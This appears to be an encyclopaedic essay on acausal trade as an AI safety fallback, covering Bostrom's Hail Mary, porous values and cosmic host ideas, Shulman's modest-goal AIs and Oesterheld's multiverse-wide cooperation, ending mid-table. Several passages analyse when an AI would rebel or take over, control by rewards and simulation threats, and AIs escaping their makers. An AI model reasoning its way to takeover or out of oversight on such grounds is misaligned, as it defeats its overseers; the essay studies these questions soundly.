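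A goal that is easy to program, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, is unlikely to be safe. An AI that pursued humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might lead to a good outcome, but Bostrom thought CEV was far too hard for anyone to code. A failed attempt might produce an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" approach, named after a long pass thrown in desperation in American football, is to make the AI follow the lead of other AIs that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse, in the hope that some of them have values close to ours.

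### Copying or obeying alien AIs

In the original version, the AI copies whatever physical structures it thinks alien superintelligences would build. It won't know exactly what they build, so its programmers have to define what counts as a good approximation. By human standards, a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure could rate the cylinder as the closer match. The programmers also have to express basic concepts like space, time and matter in code.

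In another version, the AI works out what alien AIs would tell it to do. It imagines an alien AI receiving a message that describes the first AI's situation and asks for the source code of a program to run. Nobody sends the message, and the AI acts on the answer it believes the alien AI would have given. An alien AI that is better than people at encoding values might supply a program that carries out humanity's CEV, but it might instead supply one that serves its own goals. Bostrom suggested consulting many alien AIs, perhaps by securely confining the programs they specify while those programs negotiate a joint proposal. Even the basic version requires code that can identify superintelligent agents in the AI's model of the world and predict their answers.

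A simpler variant relies on "beacons", distinctive signals that alien AIs build in their own regions because they expect an AI like ours to look for them in its world model. The alien AIs would know too little about Earth to help particular people there, and they might waste vast resources on beacons to gain more influence than their rivals. Still, this variant comes closest to acausal trade because the alien AIs act to influence an AI they will never meet, whereas an alien AI that ours merely copies or obeys doesn't have to do anything.

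Bostrom had already described the approach in his book *Superintelligence*, which a LessWrong reading group discussed in early 2015. In the comments on *Superintelligence 21*, the group's post on that part of the book, one reader called the approach a desperate move. The reader argued that the easiest and most accurate way to model alien civilisations would be to simulate their members' minds in full, which could wrong many minds. They preferred to aim the AI at a slightly different humanity, one that had taken AI safety more seriously and waited a few hundred years before building anything.

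Another reader noted that the approach can't work if every civilisation uses it, because each AI would then defer to others that are deferring too. Someone replied that the AIs could foresee this and use differences between them, such as how much energy each has left, to settle which should stop deferring. But an AI that stops deferring needs a goal of its own, and its builders presumably chose this approach because they couldn't supply one.

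### Cookies in distant regions

Bostrom's new version is a trade. A *porous value* is a goal that spans a vast region but takes few resources to satisfy at each place in it. He compared it to a sponge, which fills a large volume but leaves plenty of room for other things.

Bostrom's example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe. A cookie might be a particular one-megabyte data file. Our AI can't put a cookie in another Hubble volume, but an alien AI could make one in its own using very few resources. In return, our AI would give the aliens some influence over what it does here.

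In the wiki's toy model, an agent just happens to be better placed to make what the other wants. Bostrom proposed creating that situation on purpose. A paperclip maximiser would be a much harder trading partner to satisfy, because it always wants more.

An alien AI might value the welfare of existing individuals, or respect the biological civilisations that create superintelligences, and so use its influence to have our AI look after humanity. It wouldn't need to know who lives on Earth, because our AI would know that. Bostrom also thought that giving other AIs some say might be decent, and that other civilisations might be more likely to do the same if we did.

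The plan works only if acausal trade tends to produce cooperation. Bostrom suggested that a good future may depend on this anyway, whether or not anyone tries a Hail Mary. Unlike Nelson's proposal, his plan doesn't rely on people keeping a promise once they are safe, because the AI itself wants the cookies it trades for.

### The utility function and the galaxies

Porous values needn't be the AI's only values. Bostrom proposed combining them with another goal as follows.

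U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂, if U₁ is zero or more

U = U₁(1 + γ − γU₂) + εU₂, if U₁ is negative

U₁ measures how well the AI achieves its main goal, such as carrying out humanity's CEV. U₂ measures the porous value on a scale from 0 to 1, for example as the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie. The weight γ sets how much the porous value matters, and ε is a tiny number that makes cookies count even if U₁ is zero. With γ set to 0.1 and ε left out, the results are as follows.

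| Main goal | No alien AI builds a cookie | Half of them do | All of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U₁ = 100** | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| **U₁ = −100** | −110 | −105 | −100 |

The formula has a separate line for negative values because the top line would make a bad outcome look worse as the number of cookies grew. It multiplies U₁ by the porous term because U₁ may have no upper limit. If Bostrom had instead added γU₂ to a U₁ that counted galaxies, all the cookies in the multiverse would be worth a tenth of a galaxy to the AI.

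Suppose the programmers aim for CEV, but U₁ turns out to be the number of paperclips the AI makes. The AI might then have no interest in ordinary acausal trade, perhaps because it values only paperclips that it has caused to exist. But it would still care about U₂, so it would have a reason to please alien AIs.

Bostrom illustrated how far this might go with a maximiser that controls 10¹¹ galaxies and has a γ of 0.1. At first no alien AI builds cookies, and a trade would persuade 1 per cent of them to do so. If the AI gives up *x* galaxies for this, it breaks even when

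(10¹¹ − *x*) × (1 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 10¹¹,

which makes *x* about 10⁸, or a hundred million galaxies. The paper puts it at 10⁹, which is roughly what the formula gives when γ is 1.

Bostrom then made three pessimistic assumptions. The aliens capture only 1 per cent of the gains from the trade, 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1 per cent of the influence within that group. With his figure of 10⁹, humanity would get a thousand galaxies. With the corrected figure, the aliens would get influence over a million galaxies and humanity would get about a hundred.

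The mistake does little harm to his argument, because a hundred galaxies would still be far better than extinction. Even if only one in a million aliens had human-friendly values, humanity would get a hundredth of a galaxy, or about a billion stars if a galaxy has a hundred billion. Hostile aliens are a bigger problem for the argument. Bostrom assumed that the other AIs were, on balance, indifferent to humans, but if hostile aliens had as much influence as friendly ones, they could use it to make people worse off.

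A calculation like this can show that an AI with a slight interest in cookies might do people a great deal of good, but only if alien AIs would build cookies, and Bostrom simply assumed that 1 per cent of them could be persuaded to. It also assumes that whatever goes wrong with U₁ leaves U₂ intact. That is plausible if programmers write the two parts separately and make a mistake in only one. It is much less plausible for an AI that acquires its goals through training, as today's language models do, because nobody writes either part.

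### What to put in a cookie

Bostrom wanted the cookie to be easy for people to program and to take a superintelligence few resources to make, since those resources are wasted on an object nobody else values. It should be hard for another human-level civilisation to discover, because such a civilisation might make cookies by accident and couldn't offer what a superintelligence could. But an alien superintelligence has to be able to work out the recipe without being told. Its other activities also shouldn't produce cookies as a by-product, or their existence wouldn't show whether it meant to trade.

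A data structure seemed the obvious choice, because programmers might be able to define one without first settling what the physical world is made of. The alien AI could also make many guesses. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence trying a septillion (10²⁴) cookies, each costing no more than a floppy disk. No human-level civilisation could afford that many.

A septillion guesses, or about 2⁸⁰, could cover every combination of only 80 unknown bits, while a one-megabyte file has about eight million bits. Nearly the whole file would have to follow from a rule that distant superintelligences would think of and civilisations like ours would not. Bostrom called for a "semi-obscure Schelling point" but didn't name one. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. He noted that the recipe could be less obscure if the AI counted only cookies made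 by superintelligences.

Bostrom rejected the human genome as a recipe. Its appeal was that an AI built by a species very like ours could find it in its makers' DNA, while other AIs would have almost no chance of guessing it. An AI built by such a species might also be more likely to share human values.

If the universe is small and sparsely populated, probably nobody else has our DNA, so there is no one to trade with. If the universe is big enough for our DNA to occur elsewhere, it also contains a huge number of other species, and many of them will have built AIs that want cookies based on their own DNA. An alien AI could then build almost any plausible genome and expect some AI somewhere to want it, so the recipe would no longer single out partners whose makers resembled us.

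### Whose cookies count

The AI also needs a rule for turning cookies into a value of U₂. If U₂ is the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, the AI may have little reason to trade. Suppose that only one Hubble volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, and that U₁ can range from 0 to 100. Even if every superintelligence builds a cookie, U₂ rises by only 10⁻²⁰⁰. With γ at 0.1, that adds at most 10⁻¹⁹⁹ to U, so the AI would do better to make one more paperclip.

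Defining U₂ as the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie solves this problem but gives alien AIs a reason to copy themselves. If one of ten AIs makes 90 copies of itself, its share of the total rises from 10 to 91 per cent. Its rivals have the same incentive, and together they could use resources worth as much as the influence they are competing for.

Bostrom's remedy was a *filter*, a test for which AIs count. The AI could ignore any superintelligence whose existence resulted from the actions of another. Creating copies would then not increase an AI's weight, but an alien AI could still increase its weight by preventing others from arising. Our AI might have a similar motive to interfere with the birth of new universes, if it thought it had any chance of doing so. The filter could therefore also exclude every AI that ours might have affected. This makes it slightly more likely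 that no AI qualifies, but Bostrom preferred that to the risk of worse incentives.

Filters might also favour friendlier aliens. If people had reason to think that AIs modelled on brains were more likely to be friendly than AIs produced by genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, the filter could accept only the brain-like ones. It might instead select AIs by facts about the civilisation that built them, such as how long it took to get from some historical milestone to superintelligence. The ideal filter would accept only AIs with human-friendly values, but anyone who could program that would have much less need of the Hail Mary approach.

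### Too many buyers and too many sellers

If a very large number of alien AIs build cookies, each gets only a very small share of the influence our AI offers. Suppose that influence is worth 1,000 units in total and making a cookie takes resources worth 1 unit.

| Alien AIs that build a cookie | Influence each one gets | Total spent on cookies | Total gain to the aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 990 |
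| 500 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

Beyond a thousand, building a cookie takes more resources than it brings in. The aliens might then leave the decision to chance, so that only some of them build one, but building the cookies would still use up all the gains. To avoid this, Bostrom would give our AI a limited *catchment area* and have it ignore cookies made elsewhere. He preferred to define the area as the *N* closest AIs, where closeness could include similarity to our AI as well as distance. A fixed volume of space would work poorly because estimates of how common alien AIs are span many orders of magnitude.

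There may also be many AIs like ours that want cookies. If aliens will make our AI's favourite kind for someone else anyway, our AI can enjoy the cookies without giving anything in return. If every AI gives nothing, the aliens have no reason to make any. Bostrom expected some trade to survive, but perhaps very little.

Bostrom's solution was an *exclusivity clause*, under which a cookie counts only if an alien built it specifically to trade with our AI. He suggested testing this by asking whether there is one more cookie of type K than there would have been if our AI had wanted type K′ instead. A programmer would have to define what would have happened in that case, and the theories behind acausal trade have the same trouble when they suppose that an agent had chosen differently.

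The clause also seems to conflict with the plan to let aliens guess. An alien AI that makes all septillion candidates will make type K whether our AI wants K or K′, so its cookie fails the test. To pass, the alien AI has to predict our AI's preference well enough that it would build something different if the preference were different. A matching cookie is therefore weaker evidence of trade when the recipe is easier to find by brute force.

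Bostrom also considered making an AI keen to trade by having it value things more the earlier they exist. It would then act on behalf of alien AIs that arose before it, in return for their having built what it wanted. But at an ordinary discount rate of 1 per cent a year, something is worth about 21,000 times as much if it existed a thousand years earlier. The AI might become obsessed with absurdly early trading partners, or with the possibility that it was living much earlier than it seemed to be. A discount that levelled off would avoid this, but the aliens could still use up as many resources competing for the trade as they would gain from it.

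### Spreading bets across values

In the last part of the paper, Bostrom argued that mixing goals might be a good idea even without acausal trade. He compared it to choosing an AI's *prior*, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Programmers could pick their favorite prior, or blend several so that the AI never rules out something true. The blend may make learning a little slower, which hardly matters to a superintelligence with plenty of data. *Utility diversification* applies the same policy to goals. When resources are astronomical and a small share would satisfy most of what people want, making sure the AI gives human values some weight may matter more than keeping other values out.

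Whether this insurance is worthwhile depends on how people value additional galaxies. Suppose that our AI gives the aliens a million of its 10¹¹ galaxies, as in the corrected example, and that humans value a share at its square root, as with Alice's coin. If the attempt at CEV succeeds, humanity loses about 5 millionths of the value of having everything. If it fails, humanity gets a hundred galaxies, which are worth about 32 millionths of that value. The insurance is therefore worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 14 per cent. If people valued every galaxy equally, the chance of failure would have to be above about 99.99 per cent.

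Bostrom accepted that the case is weaker for values like these. His example is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which another happy mind adds as much to a world with ten billion of them as to a world with ten. But he thought a mixture might still help if one structure could serve two values at once. Suppose people want the world to contain as many duck-like things as possible, but aren't sure whether that means things that walk like ducks or things that quack like them. Choosing one meaning at random gives an even chance of a worthless result. An AI that valued both might find something, probably not a duck, that did nearly as well on each meaning as something chosen for that meaning alone. Bostrom thought it would be better still if the AI could find out what "duck-like" really means, but that this might be too hard to program.

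He also said that nothing in the mixture should be worse than neutral, so that people risk only a diluted future. That limit doesn't fully cover porous values, because the influence an alien AI gets in return for a harmless cookie may itself be harmful.

### Later responses

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, announced the draft as a creative use of acausal trade for when people need a solution to the control problem and lack confidence in the ones they have. Detailed published criticism is hard to find. The LessWrong reading group covered porous values in a short note, and its members discussed the book's version instead.

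Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, proposed other fallbacks, including a simple backup goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. He also suggested that researchers test early AIs with harmless "dummy goals", in case one unexpectedly becomes very powerful. But he warned that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, would have plenty of resources to spare for computations that help it achieve that goal, some of which might contain minds that suffer. A paperclip maximiser would have less room for such computations, because every computer takes up material that could have been paperclips. Gloor added in a footnote that easily satisfied AIs may be easier to compromise with, and might then pursue a maximiser's goal in exchange for benefits. An AI with only porous values would be an extreme case of this, since almost everything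 it did with its own region would depend on who offered it something in return.

The working paper *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers what each party believes about the others, which Bostrom's formula leaves out. In its model, the gains from trade depend on how likely each player thinks it is that other players have particular goals and abilities, and differences between these beliefs can reduce those gains. In Bostrom's case, an alien AI might think cookie-loving AIs so rare that the influence it could expect in return wouldn't justify making even one cookie, even if our AI would have rewarded it generously.

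*Acausal normalcy* argues that one-on-one trades are inefficient, and that a civilisation does better to produce what many others value, so that they all reward it at once. By contrast, a cookie with an exclusivity clause is valuable only to the AI it was made for. Making it wastes little if cookies take as few resources as Bostrom hoped. The greater waste is the effort spent working out what one particular stranger wants, which might instead have identified something that thousands of others would reward.

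Bostrom (2024) returned to part of the idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He suggested that giving a superintelligence a goal that needs few resources might be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want, and that such a goal could make it more cooperative. He thought human values were already largely of this kind, since people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

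## Shulman, Bostrom and the step from trade to cosmic norms

Carl Shulman was a researcher on AI risk who later wrote with Bostrom. Four years before Bostrom's paper on porous values, he had suggested building AIs with modest goals, for a more practical reason. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Shulman found this less alarming for an AI that might be able to overpower humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win a fight and has less reason to start one, because fighting risks what it could gain by cooperating.

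The AI's choice depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Suppose success is worth 100 to it and failure 0. A paperclip maximiser might value cooperation at only 1, so it should attack if its chance of winning is above 1 per cent. An AI whose wants people can satisfy with few resources might value cooperation at 99, so it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 99 per cent. Shulman therefore suggested that if people can't build reliably safe AIs, they might build ones that need few resources to satisfy, and credibly commit to making cooperation nearly as good for the AI as victory.

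The uncertainty in this argument is about who would win, and the two sides can deal with each other directly. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes that developers give an AI the small things it wants unless they notice it acting dangerously. One expected benefit is that the AI would be more willing to reveal what it wants.

Shulman also had a direct connection to Rolf Nelson, the inventor of the simulation deterrent. With Yudkowsky and four others, they wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), which argued for taking the danger seriously and suggested some strategies. Their collaboration doesn't show what either took from the other.

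Shulman clearly influenced Bostrom, but the influence is hard to trace to specific ideas. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) thanked him for extensive discussions and especially detailed comments. Ten years later, Shulman was one of sixteen people Bostrom thanked for comments on his work about the cosmic host. Neither acknowledgement credits Shulman with a particular idea.

Bostrom's website describes "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", which he wrote with Shulman, as an attempt to work out how humans might live alongside AIs with moral status and perhaps political rights. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, summarises an earlier paper of theirs from 2021, in which they pointed out that digital minds might think much faster than humans and have a far wider range of pleasure and pain. Some could be "super-beneficiaries", whose welfare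 would outweigh everyone else's in any simple total. This is a problem for any rule meant to weigh the interests of very different minds, including the cosmic norms that Bostrom later proposed.

### Anthropic capture

*Superintelligence* has a chapter on ways to control an AI, one of which is to reward it for cooperating. In one version, the makers give the AI secret strings of numbers, which it wants, as long as it behaves. The first string gives it 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it can ever have. Suppose rebelling carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing that string and all later ones, and cooperating carries a risk of less than 1 per cent. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801 of the maximum, while rebellion is worth at most 0.98, even if a successful rebel gets every string. The margin is tiny, and Bostrom warned that an AI might not trust people to keep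 handing out the strings, or might find them easy to steal.

He then described what he called *anthropic capture*, which could make rewards work better. A mature civilisation could simulate a young superintelligence, still confined to one planet, using very little of its resources. If even a modest fraction of such civilisations run many of these simulations, most young superintelligences are simulated, and each should take seriously the possibility that it is too. It might then behave however it thinks the simulators would reward.

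Whether this restrains an AI depends on its goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips. If it could almost certainly get them by cooperating, even a small chance of being in a simulation would deter it from taking over, as with Nelson's AI. A different AI might want as many paperclips as possible, and be able to make 10³⁰ of them by taking over the real world but none by cooperating there. If simulators would give it a million for good behaviour, it should still take over unless it thinks the chance that it is real is below one in 10²⁴. Bostrom concluded that such an AI might act much as if it were certain of being real.

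Anthropic capture doesn't depend on a promise that humanity might break, as Nelson's proposal does. But Bostrom's AI has to guess what the simulator wants, whereas Nelson's could read it online. If simulators who like to watch takeovers are as common and as generous as those who like cooperation, the incentives cancel out, however sure the AI is that it lives in a simulation. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the AI expects most simulators to favour cooperation, and he didn't argue that it would.

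The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* classifies the idea as a control method, but in Bostrom's account it could also happen unplanned. *A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes using it deliberately and outlines experiments to test whether AI systems that hold such a worldview deceive people less.

Anthropic capture works by ordinary causation, as Nelson's deterrent does, so it isn't acausal trade. But it introduces the idea of an AI that restrains itself because of what it thinks powerful strangers want, and Bostrom later recommended a similar attitude to everyone who builds AI.

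### The cosmic host

According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, Bostrom first mentioned a cosmic host in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, a 2022 manuscript about the layered structure of morality. There he wondered whether people should build an AI that wants to be a good cosmic citizen. He added that the AI might also cherish its parents and look after humanity in humanity's old age, and that even a little of this care could help a great deal.

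*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) develops the idea as a numbered outline. Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks one probably exists, because there are several ways it could. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. If people live in a simulation, someone is running it. A god would also count, as would a superintelligence that humans build in future.

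Bostrom's host may care what happens in places it can't physically reach. It can influence those places if their inhabitants care about something in the host's own territory and the host bases its actions in that territory on its model of how they act. This is acausal trade, though Bostrom doesn't call it that. The host can have many members, which gives them another reason to care how outsiders act. One member, A, may want people on Earth to act in a certain way because another member, B, is modelling them and will do more of what A wants if they act that way.

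Bostrom then moves from trades to *norms*, standards that apply to everyone, and describes several ways the members might come to share them. Their values might converge as they grow wiser, or because advanced technology and AI advisers push every society in the same direction. Almost every civilisation that fails to align its AI might even end up with an AI that has the same wrong goal. Members that can meet might develop norms as human societies do. Those that can't might model one another's choices and make their own depend on what they expect. Even members in conflict might all want a rule that would end it, just as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

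In 2009 Dai imagined every reflective agent adopting one compromise set of preferences. Bostrom's norms are less demanding, since a good cosmic citizen may still use some of its resources for its own purposes. They are closer to Critch's picture of an economy among civilisations that never meet. Bostrom leaves open how much say each member has. It might be one vote per civilisation or one per unit of energy, and he thinks humans shouldn't insist on whichever scheme looks fairest to them. With one vote per person, the result would depend heavily on how the host counts a super-beneficiary, or a mind that can copy itself a billion times.

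### Why AI builders should care

Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons for respecting cosmic norms. The prudential reason is that the host may treat humanity, or things humanity cares about, according to how humanity behaves. One moral reason is consideration for others. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger should respect that even if he is strong enough to shut it. Another is that the host may know better. If there are moral truths, a species as young and troubled as ours is unlikely to be the best judge of them. Morality may also partly consist of such norms.

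The moral reasons and the chance of living in a simulation don't depend on acausal reasoning. A causal decision theorist could accept both and reject only the idea that agents who never meet can influence each other by modelling each other's choices. Bostrom's proposal can therefore hold even if acausal trade doesn't work, but in that case there is less reason to expect the host's members to agree on anything or to influence places they can't reach.

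Bostrom argues that the cosmic host may want humans to build a superintelligence. People know little about cosmic norms, have little motivation to follow them and can do almost nothing beyond their own planet. A superintelligence could do much better on all three counts. If it was fully loyal to the host, it would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer that.

Bostrom tentatively infers that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. He contrasts a leading company that pauses for six months to check its safety measures with a worldwide six-month ban. The company's pause will probably end because its rivals will eventually catch up, while a ban might become permanent.

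This inference depends heavily on what sort of AI people would build. Suppose the host values a cooperative AI at 1, a hostile one at −1 and no AI at 0. Suppose also that an AI built now has a 60 per cent chance of being cooperative and is otherwise hostile, so its expected value to the host is 0.2. If a delay raised that chance to 70 per cent, the expected value of an AI would rise to 0.4. The host should then welcome the delay even if it carried almost a 50 per cent risk that nobody ever built one. Bostrom calls the effect of timing on an AI's character very unclear, so the preference for speed is weaker than it seems.

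### Do such agents exist, and do they agree?

*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a reply on the website of the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, goes further than Bostrom by treating the host as something that functions as God. It argues that people can't coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This is somewhat persuasive if the universe is very large, because humanity is then unlikely to be the first to reach superhuman intelligence. But someone who thinks that intelligent life is extremely rare, or that the universe is fairly small, can consistently hope that humans will be first.

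Having many possible kinds of host makes it more likely that at least one exists, but doesn't help anyone find out what it wants. If four independent possibilities each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be about 94 per cent. But a simulator studying history, a god and a civilisation in a distant galaxy could want different things from an AI builder. Including a superintelligence that humans have yet to build makes this harder, because what it wants will depend on what people decide now.

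*What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks Bostrom's case into assumptions that build on one another. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, coordinate on a large scale, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences must give humans a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The essay finds all of these assumptions uncertain. It calls coordination without contact the most speculative way for norms to form, because civilisations with very different minds may be bad at modelling each other and may not even share a decision theory. Coordination through contact is also difficult, because messages take so long to arrive that neighbours may be able to check only what happens at their borders.

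Many advanced civilisations might also not want to influence anyone. The essay collects proposals from the search for extraterrestrial life. In one, civilisations sleep for billions of years until the universe is cooler and they can compute more efficiently. In another, by John Smart, they turn inward and avoid sending messages because contact would make younger civilisations too much alike. Others might hide for fear of attack. The usual reply is that a few expansionist civilisations, or breakaway groups from quiet ones, would be enough to spread throughout space. That may be true of colonisation, but a group that wants more territory needn't care what happens in places it can never reach. If only a small minority of advanced civilisations take part in the host, its norms have less moral authority.

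Agreement among the members might not be good for humans either. Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control and ended up with the same goal. Such a host might prefer that humans fail at alignment too, since that would produce one more AI that shares its goal. If failed attempts instead produce greedy AIs with competing goals, the host might prefer humans to succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy. His outline doesn't settle which is more likely.

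### Can anyone know what they want?

Suppose people must give up *c* to comply with a presumed norm, and the host exists and responds with probability *h*. If it does, they gain *g* if they have guessed its wishes correctly and lose *g* if they have them backwards. Complying is worthwhile only if the guess has a probability of being right greater than ½ + *c*/(2*hg*). Even if the host certainly exists and complying requires almost no sacrifice, acting on a guess no better than a coin toss has no expected benefit. Evidence that the host exists therefore can't make up for ignorance of what it wants.

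Bostrom's partial answer is to keep options open until people, or their AIs, know more. He sees two problems with waiting. Later generations may not want to follow the norms, and people may lose some prudential reasons for complying as they learn more about their own position. The loser in Nesov's counterfactual mugging faces a similar situation, because she would have agreed to pay before she knew how the coin had landed.

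*What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests norms that very different civilisations might share: keeping accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that matters morally, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with others in proportion to how closely one's choices are linked with theirs, and avoiding irreversible steps. These suggestions are sensible, but they are meant for reflective, cooperative agents that already care about the whole universe. The essay doesn't show that most powerful agents are like that, and a paperclip maximiser has no obvious reason to prioritise preventing suffering.

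The essay also reports early experiments with language models. Several models with different philosophical outlooks amended a set of principles for an AI, clause by clause. Another model combined their amendments into two constitutions, one assuming a 10 per cent chance that a cosmic host and its norms exist and the other a 90 per cent chance. The author then gave models one of the constitutions and tested them on thirty moral dilemmas, many of which set human welfare against much larger stakes.

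GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, and Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence, and it chose the host's side more often under the 90 per cent constitution. Models had also written the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, so some of the answers may reflect familiar plots. The essay suggests that the differences between the models may come from their training and be hard to change. If so, an AI's answer about what the cosmic host wants may reflect the company that trained it more than the host.

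## Oesterheld's multiverse-wide cooperation and the models that followed

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to work out what distant agents want. Seven years before Bostrom's outline, Oesterheld had argued that people could themselves start cooperating with such agents. If the universe contains enough civilisations, some of their members will think about decisions much as people here do. Someone on Earth who takes those agents' values into account therefore has reason to expect more of them to take hers into account, although she cannot influence any of them.

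Caspar Oesterheld published this argument in August 2017, in a paper of more than a hundred pages. The idea came to him after a conversation with Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse, and he later discussed it at length with Gloor, Shulman and Brian Tomasik. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had argued in a 2015 essay, *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, that it is wise to help people with different values when this takes little sacrifice, unless they prove uncooperative. Applying that exception requires seeing how the others behave, which is impossible with a civilisation beyond reach.

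### The donation game

Oesterheld's main example simplifies Hofstadter's letter to his friends. Twenty players each answer C or D once, without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and answering D gives the player who chose it $5. The organiser tells the players that he chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

| Moves | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
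|---|---|---|
| All 20 cooperate | $38 | – |
| 19 cooperate, 1 defects | $36 | $43 |
| 1 cooperates, 19 defect | $0 | $7 |
| All 20 defect | – | $5 |

Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But suppose she treats her choice as evidence about theirs, and thinks the probability that each of them cooperates is higher by *d* if she cooperates than if she defects. Cooperating then gains her an average of 19 × $2 × *d*, or $38 × *d*, and costs her $5, so she should cooperate if *d* is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. For example, if she thinks each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of cooperating when she does and a 40 per cent chance when she doesn't, cooperating gains her $7.60 on average and costs her $5.

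If players all tend to defect for independent reasons, their choices will often match, but *d* is still zero because no player's choice is evidence about another's.

Other information can also destroy the link. In one variation, a player takes her C to the post office, where a clerk with an almost perfect record of predicting these games tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her choice now adds almost nothing to what she knows about them, so she switches to D. The clerks tell every player something similar, and nearly everyone defects. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Players who had committed beforehand to ignoring the clerk would have done better.

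Oesterheld thought that acausal reasoning rarely matters between humans, because people on Earth usually have plenty of other evidence about one another, can reward and punish each other when they meet repeatedly, and are comparatively few. We get no news from a civilisation outside the observable universe, so a person's own choice may be among the best evidence she has about it. Oesterheld therefore applied the argument to other universes and not to neighbours.

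### Similarity instead of prediction

In an appendix on related work, Oesterheld explained how his proposal differs from the usual account of acausal trade. In that account, agents have to model each other, and each cooperates only if the other does, which risks circular reasoning. In Oesterheld's version, the agents' similarity connects their choices directly, so neither has to model the other in detail. He regarded this as a special case of acausal trade that is much easier to apply. Earlier writers had mostly discussed acausal trade between superintelligent AIs, but he recommended his version to humans.

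The distant civilisations also don't have to verify that the others cooperated. In a LessWrong post, *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld compared them to a copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma. A player doesn't need to check afterwards whether her copy cooperated, as long as she knows before she chooses that it reasons as she does.

Johannes Treutlein, who later built a mathematical model of the idea in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, saw no principled distinction between the two kinds of cooperation. A person doesn't need to work out how an exact copy of herself would respond, but an agent that is only similar, in a similar situation, might respond to the same argument differently. To estimate what it would do if she cooperated, she has to think through its reasoning while it tries to think through hers. She can't work out the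 correlations before choosing, because a commitment to respond in a certain way might change what the other agent does.

Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, told Treutlein that this problem was connected to his own doubts about whether the idea has practical implications for humans, and that earlier writing had underemphasised it. The problem weakens Oesterheld's case for applying his version now. People can avoid mutual prediction only with agents very similar to themselves, and those agents are also the least likely to want something different.

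### One compromise for everyone

To illustrate what cooperating involves, Oesterheld imagined a person who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. She can achieve 1 more unit of what she wants, or create a happy, inventive society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about other things. Another agent cares only about art and interesting experiences. Its world has plenty of both but is also full of misery that it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, both do better when each serves the other's values.

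He argued that all the collaborators should go further and maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. Suppose two of them, in matching positions, each favour their own values slightly, and each can produce 10 units for herself or 11 for the other. Both will keep the 10, although each would get 11 if both produced for the other. As long as their weights differ, they can find more exchanges like this, so they should keep trading until both maximise the same sum. The participants in the 2012 discussion of a shared utility function had reached a similar conclusion by considering trade between AIs.

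Oesterheld also relied on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if a compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every collaborator does, it must amount to a weighted sum of their utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Oesterheld had no formal proof that everyone must use the same ones. Treutlein later proved that they must for the outcome to be efficient.

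Choosing the weights is harder. Equal weights don't guarantee fairness, because multiplying someone's utility function by 100 changes none of her own choices but gives her a hundred times as much say in the sum. One remedy is to score everyone's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. Oesterheld objected that a millionaire would then have to spend half her fortune on a beggar's wishes and get almost nothing back, so she would have no reason to join. He preferred weights that give every collaborator the same expected gain from the compromise, but didn't settle how to measure that gain.

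Treutlein proposed using bargaining theory to choose the outcome first, then deriving the weights from it. In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and they live in different universes. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each universe, where spending *x* units on it is worth √(2*x*) to him. If each serves only their own goal, Bob gains much less from his fifth unit than he would from the first unit Alice spent on his goal.

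| | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| **Each serves their own goal** | 10 | 3.16 |
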